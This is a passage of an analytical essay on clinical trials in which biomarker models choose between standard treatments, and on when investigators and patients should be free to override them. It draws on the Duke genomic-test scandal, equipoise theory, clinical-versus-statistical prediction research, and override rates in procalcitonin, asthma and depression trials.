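Five years later the Office of Research Integrity, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), found that Potti had committed research misconduct. According to HHS's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), he had altered data sets to make predictors look more accurate. He reversed the responses of 24 of 133 patients in the doxorubicin test data and changed values in the cisplatin data given to the NCI. Journals retracted the nine published papers named in the finding. Potti neither admitted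 nor denied the findings, and he accepted five years of supervision for any federally funded health research. According to Bloomberg Law's *Patients, Researchers Demand Further Prosecution in Duke Case* (2015), patients and researchers called the outcome lenient and criticised the focus on Potti alone. The Cancer Letter's *ORI’s Deal with Potti Doesn’t Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015) also noted that the settlement left out Duke's responsibility.

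The finding does not establish that every error Baggerly and Coombes uncovered was deliberate. They regarded shifted rows and swapped labels as common mistakes, easy to make in a spreadsheet. A trial needs protection against them even if everyone involved is honest.

### What the Institute of Medicine asked for

The NCI and Duke had asked the Institute of Medicine for help in July 2010. Its committee recommended a sequence of checks before any such test guides treatment. Developers should first lock the whole calculation, from the raw measurements to the final classification. They should then confirm the locked model on samples not used to build it, ideally without knowing the patients' outcomes, and make the data and code available for others to check. A certified clinical laboratory should then validate the test. The committee called the end of this process a "bright line", and a test that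 changes after that point must be validated again.

The Duke tests had failed at each of these stages. The team had used different thresholds for breast and ovarian tumours, so it could not have been validating one locked model. It had also used at least three formulas to combine predictions for single drugs into a prediction for a combination. One formula added four probabilities and subtracted their product. If each probability is 0.5, this gives 1.94. A probability can't exceed 1, so the team rescaled the results. Baggerly and Coombes could not tell which formula the team claimed to have validated.

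Independent validation was just as weak. The team reported testing its cisplatin model on ovarian cancer cells and ovarian tumours, but the trial used it for lung cancer. Potti wrote in a March 2008 grant application that it was "probably a little bit premature" to use the pemetrexed test to sort patients, although the trial that used that test to choose drugs had been on the public registry since October 2007. The vinorelbine test in the same trial appears never to have been published.

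The committee also wanted developers to consult the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before validation begins, and to ask early whether a trial needs an investigational device exemption. This is the FDA's permission to use an unapproved device, which can include a diagnostic test, in a study on people. Duke's ethics committee had believed that its trials didn't need one because the FDA did not count computational models as devices, and because the tests only chose among standard therapies and so posed no significant risk in any case.

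In 2009 the FDA wrote to the Duke investigators that the tests needed to go through the exemption process. The investigators changed the protocols and wrote back to ask for clarification, but the FDA has no record of receiving their letter. When no reply came, the ethics committee decided that no exemption was necessary. Its chair later accepted that this was a mistake, because the tests directed patients' treatment. The Institute of Medicine thought an FDA review would probably have uncovered some of the problems, though it acknowledged that nobody can know.

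A drug can be an accepted treatment for a disease and still be the wrong one for a particular patient. If a model has any real influence on which drug patients get, it can harm them by causing some to receive the less effective one. The ethics committee's argument about standard therapies doesn't account for this harm, and the same argument could be made for any trial in which a model chooses between SoC1 and SoC2.

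### Reviewing the patient and reviewing the model

Because both regimens were accepted treatments, the errors were also very hard for oncologists to notice while treating patients. An order for pemetrexed and gemcitabine looked normal because guidelines allowed that regimen. Tumour growth would not have revealed the error either, because many advanced lung cancers grow despite treatment.

A doctor's own results would not have given much warning either. Suppose the right drug shrinks tumours in 40% of patients and the wrong one in 25%. A doctor who treats ten patients can expect four responses if the test works and two or three if its labels are reversed. But even with a working test, about one doctor in six would see two responses or fewer by chance. An oncologist who asked why the test should be trusted would have heard a biologically plausible explanation about DNA-repair genes, but those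 genes had not come from the model.

These trials therefore needed two kinds of oversight. In patient-level oversight, a clinician checks whether the model's choice suits the patient. In model-level oversight, someone with access to the data and code checks whether the model's choices can be trusted. The hypothetical woman with the weak heart needs patient-level oversight, because her model may be sound but lack her heart scan. The Duke patients needed model-level oversight, because even doctors with complete freedom to override the model could have done little about a reversed label when nothing about an individual patient would have prompted an override.

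In January 2010, an amendment to the advanced lung trial made the choice of drugs depend on the tumour's type under the microscope as well as on the cisplatin test. Patients with squamous tumours that the test classed as resistant to cisplatin would now get docetaxel instead of pemetrexed. Tumour type is in an ordinary pathology report, so a treating doctor could have raised it for a particular patient before the protocol changed, but no pathology report would have revealed a problem with the cisplatin data.

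Model-level review can fail too, as Duke's external review did. The reviewers depended on what the university gave them, and the Institute of Medicine estimated that a thorough review would have taken four to six weeks of intensive work. A simple check of the totals would also have missed the 24 patients whose response labels were reversed in the doxorubicin data. Twelve were wrong in each direction, so the totals of 34 responders and 99 non-responders still matched the original study. Only comparing individual patients with the source could reveal the change. Scientific colleagues were not much of a safeguard either. None of the 162 co-authors Duke eventually contacted about 40 of Potti's papers had asked for a retraction before then.

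The NCI had been more cautious with another of the team's tests, a score for the risk of lung cancer relapse. Under the original proposal, a multicentre trial would have used the score to direct treatment. The NCI worried that differences between laboratory batches might distort the score, so it insisted on a design in which the score did not determine anyone's therapy. It later obtained the code, found the model unstable, and had the score removed from the trial.

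### Was anyone harmed?

Nobody knows whether the allocation harmed any patient. Both lung trials used the tests to assign every patient, so neither had a comparison group whose treatment was chosen without them. The breast cancer trial was randomised but stopped after enrolling about a fifth of its planned patients. For the advanced lung trial, the final registry entry copied by ClinicalTrials.Veeva acknowledges that the model's irreproducibility suggests "inaccurate patient assignments". The investigators therefore planned to pool the two groups' outcomes instead of comparing them.

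Later evidence suggests that a wrong choice in the trial for early-stage lung cancer may have done little harm on average. eviQ, an Australian reference site for cancer treatment, summarises a trial published in 2020 that compared the same two drug pairs. Half the patients were alive without a relapse after 37.3 months on cisplatin and vinorelbine, and after 38.9 months on cisplatin and pemetrexed. But some patients could still have done much better on one pair than the other, and the Duke tests were supposed to identify those patients. The comparison also doesn't apply to advanced lung cancer, where the test could lead to a patient receiving no platinum drug at all.

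Some patients believe they were harmed. mathbabe's blog post *Duke deans drop the ball on scientific misconduct* (2015) quotes a news report about a woman with stage 3 breast cancer who said she still had side effects from the wrong chemotherapy. The drugs may well have caused her side effects, but that doesn't show that the other regimen would have spared her or treated her cancer better. Retraction Watch's *It’s official* (2015) mentions several lawsuits that ended in settlements, which don't establish harm either.

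The testing itself could also burden patients, whichever drug they got. The cisplatin test needed fresh frozen tissue, so anyone in the advanced lung trial who had none stored from their diagnosis had to agree to another biopsy.

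## Why should an investigator be free to refuse the model's choice?

Freedom to refuse the model's choice matters when the model may be sound but the investigator knows something about the patient that it leaves out, as with the woman with the weak heart. It would not have protected the Duke patients, because nothing in an individual patient's record could have revealed a reversed label. Massella and colleagues take the broadest view of this freedom, arguing that investigators should always be able to reject the output and prescribe any other drug treatment they consider best for the patient, even if it is neither SoC1 nor SoC2.

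They argue only briefly that investigators should be free to refuse the model's choice. Even the developers of a complex algorithm may not fully understand its output, so the people who use it should keep their discretion and know that an algorithm produced the result. This is a good reason for caution about opaque models, but it doesn't establish a right to refuse in every case, such as when the model is a simple, well-tested score. A fuller argument draws on the information that models leave out, a doctor's duty to the patient, and the need for someone to be responsible for the prescription.

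### Information the model leaves out

A model based on gene activity estimates how the disease will respond to treatment. A doctor also has to consider the patient's other illnesses and medicines, how frail they are, and what they want. For example, the model might predict that a man with rheumatoid arthritis will respond best to rituximab, which he would receive by infusion at a hospital. If he lives three hours from the hospital, he may prefer a drug he can inject at home.

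A sponsor could build some of these facts into the model. For example, a rule against anthracyclines below a certain level of heart function needs no training data. An algorithm would find it much harder to learn how a less familiar condition changes a patient's response. Each of the arthritis models learned from around 70 patients, so a condition that affects 3% of patients would have appeared in about two of them. Patients' wishes are even harder to include, because many patients form a preference only after a doctor has explained the options, and someone would have to decide how many extra percentage points in the chance of response justify a three-hour journey.

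The sponsor could instead exclude such patients at entry. This protects them, but the trial then covers mainly healthier patients, about whom doctors already had fewer doubts. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, treats this as an ethical failing as well as a scientific one, because a trial run under overly special conditions can't influence ordinary practice. Exclusion at entry also doesn't protect a patient whose kidneys get worse later, whether before the first dose or between doses.

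Both replies reduce the number of cases in which the investigator knows something decisive, but neither eliminates them. The argument therefore supports letting investigators act on particular facts that the model lacks, but not letting them refuse its choice only because they interpret the same data differently.

### Duty of care and equipoise

A doctor may not knowingly give a patient a worse treatment to follow a protocol. According to the HTA Glossary's entry on *equipoise*, many people hold that doctors who do research cannot waive their duty to act in their patients' best interests. Doctors have a similar duty in law. If an investigator believes that SoC2 is better for her patient, giving SoC1 because the protocol names it looks like a breach.

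The same objection would rule out most randomised trials. Researchers usually answer that a trial is acceptable while there is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better. *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) distinguishes two accounts of who has to be uncertain. The legal scholar Charles Fried held that it was the individual doctor, while Benjamin Freedman held that it was the community of expert practitioners.

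Freedman thought that the individual version, which he called theoretical equipoise, was too fragile. It requires the evidence for the two treatments to balance exactly, so even a slight hunch destroys it. He mentions a breast cancer trial that closed for lack of patients, largely because the investigators already preferred one of the treatments. His alternative, clinical equipoise, exists when competent experts honestly disagree. A doctor can strongly prefer one treatment and still take part, as long as she recognises that responsible colleagues prefer the other. Freedman's reason is that good medicine is a product of professional consensus. He writes that doctors earn a licence by showing that they have acquired validated knowledge, not "a superior capacity for guessing".

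This answer holds when an investigator merely favours SoC2. If experts are divided, she wrongs nobody by following an allocation to SoC1, whether it was made at random or by a model. So the duty of care supports a narrower freedom to refuse than Massella and colleagues want.

Experts who disagree about the best treatment for a population may still agree about a particular patient. Oncologists can be divided over SoC1 and SoC2 for breast cancer in general while largely agreeing that a woman with a weakened heart should avoid an anthracycline when another standard regimen is available. For her there is no equipoise, and the duty of care applies in full. Freedman's account suggests asking whether the investigator's reason for refusing the model's choice would convince competent colleagues. A heart scan probably would, but the investigator's impression that past patients did well on SoC2 probably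 wouldn't.

The test also helps with a problem raised by *In the Literature* (2004), an article in a medical ethics journal. When experts are divided and a doctor must still judge independently, she will tend to rely on the same weak grounds that made individual judgement unreliable. Asking for a reason that colleagues would accept filters out many of those grounds.

Some bioethicists, including Franklin Miller and Howard Brody, reject the framework because, they argue, a trial is research and should not be judged by the ethics of treatment. If they are right, the duty of care is a weaker reason for overrides, but the sponsor can no longer use equipoise as a defence either. The investigator would still have to protect participants from avoidable harm, which is enough to justify an override for the woman with the weak heart.

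### When a model names the better treatment

A sponsor whose model estimates 72% for SoC1 and 64% for SoC2 is claiming that SoC1 is the better treatment for that patient, which nobody claims about a treatment assigned at random. Experts who accept such a model may not be able to remain uncertain about which treatment is better for her.

If the evidence for the model has not yet convinced experts, equipoise remains. Under Freedman's test, an unproven model's output has the same standing as a doctor's hunch. The investigator may follow it, since experts regard either treatment as acceptable. But the sponsor can't argue that an override deprives the patient of a better treatment, because nobody has shown that it does.

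If the evidence has convinced experts that the model chooses better than doctors, equipoise is gone for the patients it can classify, and doctors ought to offer them its choice. A sponsor that defends binding assignments on this ground undermines its own case for the trial, because it can hardly justify a control group whose doctors choose without the model. Even proof of the model's accuracy would not justify binding assignments, since ordinary practice lets a doctor depart from the best-supported recommendation for a good reason.

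Restricting overrides is easier to defend in a biomarker-strategy trial, where experts are uncertain about the method of choosing treatment. The trial can compare choosing with the model and choosing without it only if investigators mostly follow the model in the group assigned to it. This argument doesn't require anyone to believe that the model is right about a particular patient.

That defence doesn't apply when the model only chooses background treatment in a trial of a new drug. Freedman requires a trial to begin in equipoise and to be designed so that it can be expected to resolve the disagreement. Such a trial may meet both conditions for the new drug, but the model chooses background treatment for both arms, so forcing investigators to follow its choices doesn't show whether it chooses well. Requiring this might make treatment more uniform between hospitals, though a short written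 rule could do that too. The broad freedom that Massella and colleagues recommend is easiest to defend in such a trial, provided that investigators commit to SoC1 or SoC2 before randomisation, so that a patient's arm can't influence the choice.

Freedman also criticised attempts to preserve equipoise by keeping doctors ignorant of interim trial results. He compared agreeing not to see them to a doctor not calling the laboratory for a patient's test results. OPTIMA withheld patients' test results from doctors, but it did so to prevent bias. Expert disagreement about chemotherapy could justify the trial even if doctors saw the results. Still, a doctor who doesn't know the test score can't tell the patient how close she came to the other treatment.

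### Who answers for the prescription

When a prescription harms a patient, someone has to explain what happened, remedy the harm if possible, and face the consequences. A model can do none of this. The investigator signs the order, and it seems unfair to hold her responsible for a decision she had no power to change, so accountability appears to require that she be free to refuse the model's choice.

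In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how this reasoning can go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Early news reports blamed human error, although managers had ignored earlier problems with the plant's filters and the control room's designers had not given the operators the reading they needed.

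Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display indicated that no dose had been delivered, so technicians repeated the treatment. Newspapers blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the press reported the accidents.

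Doctors who followed the Duke tests but hadn't built them were in much the same position as those technicians. The investigator whose patient has a weak heart is more exposed to blame. If the patient develops heart failure on SoC1, a reviewer will quickly find the scan in the record and the investigator's signature on the order. The reviewer may learn only much later that the screen showed just "SoC1" and that the result arrived on a Friday evening.

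A nominal freedom to refuse can therefore leave an investigator worse off than a binding assignment would, because she can no longer point to the sponsor's rule and the sponsor can point to her signature. The argument from accountability supports a freedom to refuse only if the investigator has the information and time to use it and the sponsor remains answerable for the model. Elish studied public blame, mainly in America, and set legal liability aside. Her cases show that operators can take the blame for a system's failure, but not how often they do.

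### The record of statistical prediction

About seventy years of research on human judgement gives reason to doubt that investigators who depart from a model's choice are usually justified. The arguments for leaving them free to do so rely on the assumption that they are.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making a prediction from facts about a person: having an expert weigh them informally, or combining them with a fixed formula. He counted between 16 and 20 studies that had made this comparison, and in all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better (quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). The experts sometimes had extra information (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*).

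William Grove and colleagues later analysed 136 such studies in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). At most 5% favoured the expert, according to a summary that Pollock also quotes. The formulas' advantage did not depend on the type of expert or their experience. The experts did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview. This is a problem for the argument from missing information, because doctors learn many of the things that a biomarker model leaves out by interviewing patients.

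A common explanation is that people are good at gathering information but poor at combining it. They weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, while a formula gives the same answer every time. Overrides bring this inconsistency back into the trial, so two patients with identical tumours and heart scans may get different regimens because they saw different doctors. Overrides can also make treatment unequal between groups, for instance if doctors make exceptions more readily for confident patients or underestimate how much chemotherapy older people can tolerate. Models have biases too. Massella and colleagues warn that disparities in the training data can make a model less accurate for some groups, and a doctor who notices this could correct it.

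Meehl accepted that experts should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. The weak heart is the same kind of exception. But Robyn Dawes and colleagues wrote in 1989, in a passage quoted by CogSci Summaries, that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'". If so, a general freedom to override could lower accuracy overall even though some overrides are plainly right. Whether it does so in a particular trial depends on how often the overrides are right and how much is at stake when they are wrong.

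It is less clear how far this record applies to a choice between two cancer regimens. Meehl was cautious about generalising, and the early studies predicted a narrow range of outcomes, such as success in training, reoffending, and recovery from psychosis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, reports only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, objects that the comparisons took place in the laboratory and tested isolated decisions. A doctor treating a patient makes a series of decisions and can often correct an early one.

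Studies closer to medical practice are also less favourable to formulas. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found that diagnostic rules were rarely superior to doctors. No rule both missed a smaller share of diagnoses and correctly ruled out the disease in more patients, and an improvement in one usually came with a decline in the other. The studies tested the rules on their own, so they don't show whether a doctor using a rule would do better or worse than either alone.

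Most of this research concerns prognosis, but choosing between SoC1 and SoC2 requires comparing two possible outcomes, and nobody observes both in the same patient. A formula can beat doctors at predicting relapse and still be no help in choosing a drug. The average record of tested formulas is also weak evidence about a new one, since the discredited Duke predictors were formulas too. The research justifies a presumption in favour of a model that has been validated for choosing treatment, when the investigator has no information beyond the model's. It gives much less support to an untested model, or to a rule that stops an investigator from acting on a heart scan the model did not use.

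### Overrides on stated grounds

A protocol can give investigators partial freedom by letting them refuse the model's choice only for listed safety reasons. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout similarly recommend relying on statistical prediction rules and ignoring tempting evidence to the contrary "except in extreme cases". The list might include a known contraindication, a dangerous drug interaction, or a recent decline in heart or kidney function, so an investigator could act on the heart scan but not on a hunch.

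The list of exceptions is hard to write. A broken leg is by definition something that the people who built the formula did not include, and the same people may well write the exceptions. If they had thought of a particular drug interaction, they could have built it into the model. The protocol therefore needs an open category for other serious concerns, with a written reason required. But an investigator who simply prefers SoC2 can nearly always cite some side effect of SoC1, so a loosely worded category would let investigators refuse the model's choice whenever they liked.

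A list limited to safety also leaves out good reasons that concern benefit. Suppose an investigator learns that a patient's cancer has already grown during treatment with a drug very similar to SoC1. The investigator has strong grounds to expect SoC1 to fail, but it may be no more dangerous for this patient than for anyone else. Freedman's test handles this case better, because most colleagues would accept the reason. In a trial that tests the model's choices, a rule that allows overrides for specific, documented reasons like this seems easier to defend than either extreme. It protects patients like the woman with the weak heart and leaves the comparison between methods largely intact.

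### The patient's own refusal

Patients can refuse the model's choice whatever the protocol requires of their doctors. "We do not conscript patients to serve as subjects in clinical trials," Freedman writes. Refusal is often easier when both treatments are standard, because a patient who declines SoC1 can usually get SoC2 outside the trial. It is harder if the trial is also her only way to get a new drug. She may then accept a chemotherapy regimen she doesn't want in order to keep her place, unless the protocol lets her take SoC2 and stay.

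The investigator needs the freedom to refuse even though the patient can refuse too. A patient who hears only that the trial has selected SoC1 has no reason to suspect that her heart scan makes it a poor choice. Even if she agrees to the treatment, offering it may still be wrong. Freedman argues that acceding to a patient who insists on an inferior treatment may sometimes be acceptable, but that offering her one violates competent practice.

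He also argues that an investigator with a firm preference, based on more than a hunch, may be obliged to disclose it to the patient while explaining that other experts disagree. When the model's assignment is binding, this disclosure is an indirect way to override it. The investigator can't prescribe SoC2, but she can tell the patient that she would choose it, and many patients will then decline SoC1. The trial's records will show a patient's refusal, even though the doctor's judgement prompted it.

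## How often do clinicians overrule biomarker algorithms in trials?

In trials that report a figure, clinicians and patients set aside between about 8% and 35% of an algorithm's recommendations. Most of those trials tested simple rules based on one to three measurements, which a doctor can check quickly, rather than models that combine many genes. The treatments were established, and a doctor, a patient or both could depart from the advice. But the trials counted different things, which explains some of the variation in the figures.

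### Stopping antibiotics on a blood test

Procalcitonin is a protein whose level in the blood rises during a bacterial infection and falls as the infection clears. Doctors use it to help decide whether a patient needs antibiotics and when it is safe to stop them. Stopping on day five and continuing to day eight are both ordinary practice, so an algorithm used to guide when to stop is selecting between standard options.

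Procalcitonin algorithms vary little in their rules for stopping antibiotics. *Effect of procalcitonin-guided antibiotic treatment on clinical outcomes* (Wirz, Meier and colleagues, 2018) pooled data on 4,482 patients from 11 intensive care trials. The main criteria for stopping were a procalcitonin level below 0.5 micrograms per litre or a drop of 80% from its peak.

ProHOSP, a Swiss trial that Philipp Schuetz and colleagues published in 2009, tested an algorithm that used procalcitonin levels to advise for or against antibiotics in patients with lower respiratory tract infections. The protocol let doctors give antibiotics against the advice in listed situations, such as when a patient was unstable or needed intensive care. Patients in the procalcitonin group took antibiotics for 5.7 days on average, compared with 8.7 days in the control group, and the two groups had similar rates of serious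 complications.

The French PRORATA trial (2010) left the final decision to the doctor. It assigned 311 intensive care patients to a procalcitonin algorithm for starting and stopping antibiotics, and 319 to usual care. Over 28 days, the procalcitonin group had 14.3 days without antibiotics and the control group had 11.6, according to *Antibiotic De-Escalation in the Intensive Care Unit*.

Lisboa and colleagues report in *Do we need new trials of procalcitonin-guided antibiotic therapy?* that doctors in the PRORATA trial overruled its algorithm 21% of the time when patients entered. They think the doctors were right, because the algorithms advise against antibiotics when procalcitonin is very low, and the level is often low in some serious bacterial infections, such as pneumonia in patients on a ventilator. They write that intensive care doctors "almost always wisely overrule" this advice.

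"Almost always" and 21% can both be true because they have different denominators. For many patients entering such a trial, the algorithm recommends antibiotics and the doctor agrees, so there is nothing to overrule. If the algorithm advised against antibiotics for a quarter of patients, an override rate of 21% of all patients would mean doctors rejected most of that advice.

The SAPS trial (2016), in 16 Dutch hospitals, used procalcitonin only to guide when to stop antibiotics. The intervention consisted solely of advice, according to the protocol, *Stop Antibiotics on guidance of Procalcitonin Study (SAPS)*. *Cost-effectiveness of procalcitonin testing to guide antibiotic treatment duration* reports that the attending doctor also saw the daily readings, and that 761 patients were treated with procalcitonin guidance and 785 without. The guided patients had shorter antibiotic treatment, and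 fewer of them had died after 28 days and after a year, as *Biomarkers to guide sepsis management* reports. The investigators had planned to show only that guidance did not raise mortality by more than eight percentage points. A later British trial did not find lower mortality, so it would be unwise to credit the advice with saving lives.

In a reply to Lisboa and colleagues, three of the SAPS investigators suggested that so many doctors may give antibiotics for too long because they fear undertreatment (van Oers, Nijsten and de Lange, 2018). An adherence figure can't show whether doctors depart from an algorithm out of good judgment or fear. Both research groups may be right, since they have different decisions in mind. Withholding antibiotics from someone who may have sepsis can be fatal, while stopping them in a patient who has been improving for a week is much less risky.

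### ADAPT-Sepsis: advice without the readings

ADAPT-Sepsis withheld biomarker readings from doctors, as OPTIMA withheld its scores. The trial enrolled 2,760 adults with suspected sepsis in 41 British intensive care units. Hospital laboratories entered each day's result in a central web system, which generated written advice for the treating doctors (Dark, Hossain and colleagues, 2025, *Biomarker-guided antibiotic duration for hospitalized patients with suspected sepsis*).

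For patients in the procalcitonin group, doctors received a strong recommendation to stop antibiotics if the level was below 0.25 micrograms per litre, and a milder one if it was between 0.25 and 0.50 or had fallen by more than 80%. Otherwise, the advice was to continue usual care. Doctors of patients in a second group received similar advice based on C-reactive protein, another marker of inflammation. Patients in the third group had no research test, and their doctors always received the usual-care advice, after a delay that kept them from guessing the reason. None of the advice was mandatory. Because the recommendation to stop came in two strengths, doctors could learn a little about how clear the case was, which they could not do from OPTIMA's yes-or-no email.

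Patients in the procalcitonin group had antibiotics for 9.8 days on average, compared with 10.7 days with standard care, a difference of 0.88 days (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.58). The average in the C-reactive protein group was 10.6 days, almost the same as with standard care. The advice was worded the same way for both markers, but procalcitonin triggered the strong recommendation to stop earlier and more often. A small reduction in antibiotic use can therefore occur because a marker rarely triggers advice to stop, rather than because doctors ignore the advice.

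After 28 days, 20.9% of the procalcitonin group and 19.4% of the standard-care group had died. The upper end of the confidence interval for the difference in mortality was 5.32 percentage points, narrowly within the trial's safety margin of 5.4, but for C-reactive protein it was 5.45, which exceeded the margin.

Dark and colleagues say that doctors in the standard-care group may have continued antibiotics because they were waiting for advice to stop, which never came for those patients. If so, the doctors were treating the absence of a recommendation as a recommendation to continue. Dark and colleagues find it reassuring that initial antibiotic courses in this group were shorter than the average for standard care in earlier open trials.

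As in OPTIMA, some doctors exercised their judgement before the algorithm had advised anything. The treating team declined to enter 148 eligible patients.

The main report covers how often the system produced each kind of advice but leaves the process evaluation, which usually examines how staff used an intervention, to a later publication. The average reduction of 0.88 days doesn't show how many doctors followed the advice. They might have followed most of it and stopped treatment slightly sooner than they otherwise would have, or followed it in a few patients and stopped much sooner.

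### When doctors follow too little of the advice

The American ProACT trial enrolled 1,656 patients with suspected lower-airway infections at 14 hospitals. Doctors saw the procalcitonin result and a prescribing guideline, which they followed 64.8% of the time. The trial found no reduction in antibiotic use.

*Impact of adherence to procalcitonin antibiotic prescribing guideline recommendations* used the trial's data to simulate what would have happened if doctors had followed the guideline's advice on low procalcitonin readings more often. In hospital, adherence would have had to reach 84% for the trial to detect a reduction in days of antibiotics, which means doctors would have had to cut their departures from the guideline by more than half. The simulation counted only days of antibiotics, so it can't show whether the extra patients who went without them would have been safe.

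Adherence to biomarker algorithms can be high. In *Duration of antibiotic therapy in critically ill patients*, a trial of a protocol based on C-reactive protein, adherence was 92.2% in the biomarker group and 89.4% in the control group, which had its own protocol for good antibiotic practice. Because adherence was high in both groups, the biomarker advice itself is unlikely to explain it. It may be high simply because staff had agreed to follow strict rules for every patient.

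Outside trials, adherence can be much lower. *Adherence to a procalcitonin-guided antibiotic treatment protocol in patients with severe sepsis* looked back at 67 patients in a surgical intensive care unit. Doctors followed the advice to stop antibiotics in only 8 of 26 patients. For 25 of the 67, the unit had not measured procalcitonin often enough to support a decision. Low adherence can therefore mean that a doctor considered the result and made a clinical judgement to disagree, but it can also mean that no result arrived or that nobody looked at it.

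### Asthma patients who declined the advice

Patients made most of the departures from the treatment advice in the asthma trial reported in *Composite type-2 biomarker strategy versus a symptom–risk-based algorithm to adjust corticosteroid dose* (Heaney, Busby and colleagues, 2021). People with severe asthma often take high doses of corticosteroids, which can have serious side effects. Some of them benefit little because their symptoms don't come from the type of inflammation that steroids suppress.

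The trial's software scored three markers of that inflammation, two in the blood and one in the breath, from 0 to 2, then averaged the scores and rounded the result. It advised lowering the dose for an average of 0, keeping it for 1 and raising it for 2. If a marker result was missing, it advised keeping the dose. A doctor could easily have checked this by hand, although the first published table had slightly wrong cutoffs. A breath reading of exactly 30 scored 1 in that table but scores 2 in the *Correction to Lancet Respir Med 2021; 9* (2021).

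The trial assigned 240 patients to this algorithm and 61 to one based on symptoms and recent attacks, so it compared two algorithms rather than an algorithm and a doctor's judgement. Coordinators passed on the advice after visits every eight weeks, and an investigator saw patients if there was concern about their asthma or a change in treatment. Patients who declined the advice stayed in the trial.

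Patients in the biomarker group followed 1,041 of 1,224 recommendations (85%), but only 273 of the 419 recommendations to change the dose (65%). By subtraction, they followed about 95% of the recommendations to carry on as before. Overall adherence therefore depends heavily on how often an algorithm recommends a change. If this one had done so twice as often and patients had responded in the same way, overall adherence would have been about 75%.

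The most common reason for not following the algorithm's advice was the patient's choice. Adherence varied widely between centres and declined as the trial went on. Patients who refused to lower their dose had worse symptoms and poorer lung function than those who agreed, but their biomarkers were no different. Their reluctance is understandable, since they were being asked to take less medicine while they still felt ill. Heaney and colleagues suggest that explaining more fully why symptoms and steroid dose can be unrelated might have persuaded some of them.

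These refusals make the trial's result hard to interpret. The main analysis was by intention to treat, which compares patients by the group they were assigned to, whatever they went on to do. After 48 weeks, 28.4% of the biomarker group and 18.5% of the control group were on a lower dose. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.71 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 3.63), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

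The per-protocol analysis included only the 121 patients who attended every visit and, with a few exceptions, followed every recommendation. Among them, 30.7% of the biomarker group and 5.0% of the control group were on a lower dose, and the odds ratio rose to 11.48 (1.35 to 97.83).

The biomarker group's figure hardly changed between the two analyses, but the control group's fell sharply because only 20 control patients remained and just one of them had lowered the dose. Those 20 also had more symptoms than the biomarker patients in the same analysis. The control algorithm recommended a lower dose only when symptoms were mild, so a group with many symptoms had little chance of a reduction. The odds ratio dropped to 4.54 when Heaney and colleagues readmitted patients who had departed from the plan once, and to 2.64 when they allowed two departures, so the apparent benefit shrank as the analysis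 came closer to the groups the trial randomised.

A later analysis of patients whose asthma was uncontrolled at the start is more persuasive, because it selects patients by a feature they had before randomisation. In that subgroup, 26.4% of patients on the biomarker algorithm lowered their dose, compared with 5.7% of controls. But Heaney and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the other results, and it includes only 35 controls.

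The trial also illustrates why comparing outcomes can't show whether overrides were right. In the biomarker group, patients who did not follow the advice had severe asthma attacks at a rate 64% higher than those who did. But the patients who refused a lower dose were already more ill, and people who feel their asthma getting worse are more likely both to keep their steroids and to have an attack, so the higher rate doesn't show that ignoring the algorithm harmed them. The analysis adjusted for symptoms at the start of the trial, which can't account for how someone felt on the day they refused. The same problem arises when a doctor overrules a model for a frail patient who then does badly.

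### A model that allocates therapy for depression

*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) tested a machine-learning model in four psychological treatment services in northern England. These services usually start most patients on a low-intensity treatment, such as guided self-help, and move them to longer psychotherapy if that fails. The trial randomised 30 clinicians, who assessed 951 patients by telephone.

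For half the clinicians, software recommended low- or high-intensity treatment during the call. The model used symptom scores, personality traits, employment, and race and ethnicity to estimate a patient's chance of recovery. Like PROFILE's blood test, it is prognostic. Patients with a poor outlook were classed as "complex" cases and went straight to high-intensity treatment. So did patients with certain disorders, under separate rules that followed national guidelines. Clinicians and patients discussed the recommendation and decided together.

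The treatment matched the recommendation for 523 of 583 patients (89.7%). Clinicians in the control group entered the same data but saw no recommendation, and their choices matched what the model would have recommended for only 63.3% of patients. Few studies of overrides have this kind of baseline for what clinicians choose without the model.

The trial allows an estimate using the earlier formula, override rate = d × r. If the control group is a guide, clinicians working without the model would have disagreed with it for 36.7% of patients (d). When clinicians saw the recommendation, the treatment differed from it for 10.3%. That makes r about 28%, so the patient got the model's choice in roughly seven out of ten disagreements. The estimate is rough because the control clinicians were following the services' usual policy rather than judging freely, patients had a say, and the model's group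 contained more complex cases.

The model's recommendation also appears to have replaced some consultation among clinicians. Each group had fifteen clinicians with similar time available, but those with the model assessed 583 patients and the others 368. Delgadillo and colleagues explain that control clinicians sometimes had to consult colleagues or supervisors before deciding. They count the time saved as a gain in efficiency, but it may also mean that fewer patients got a second opinion.

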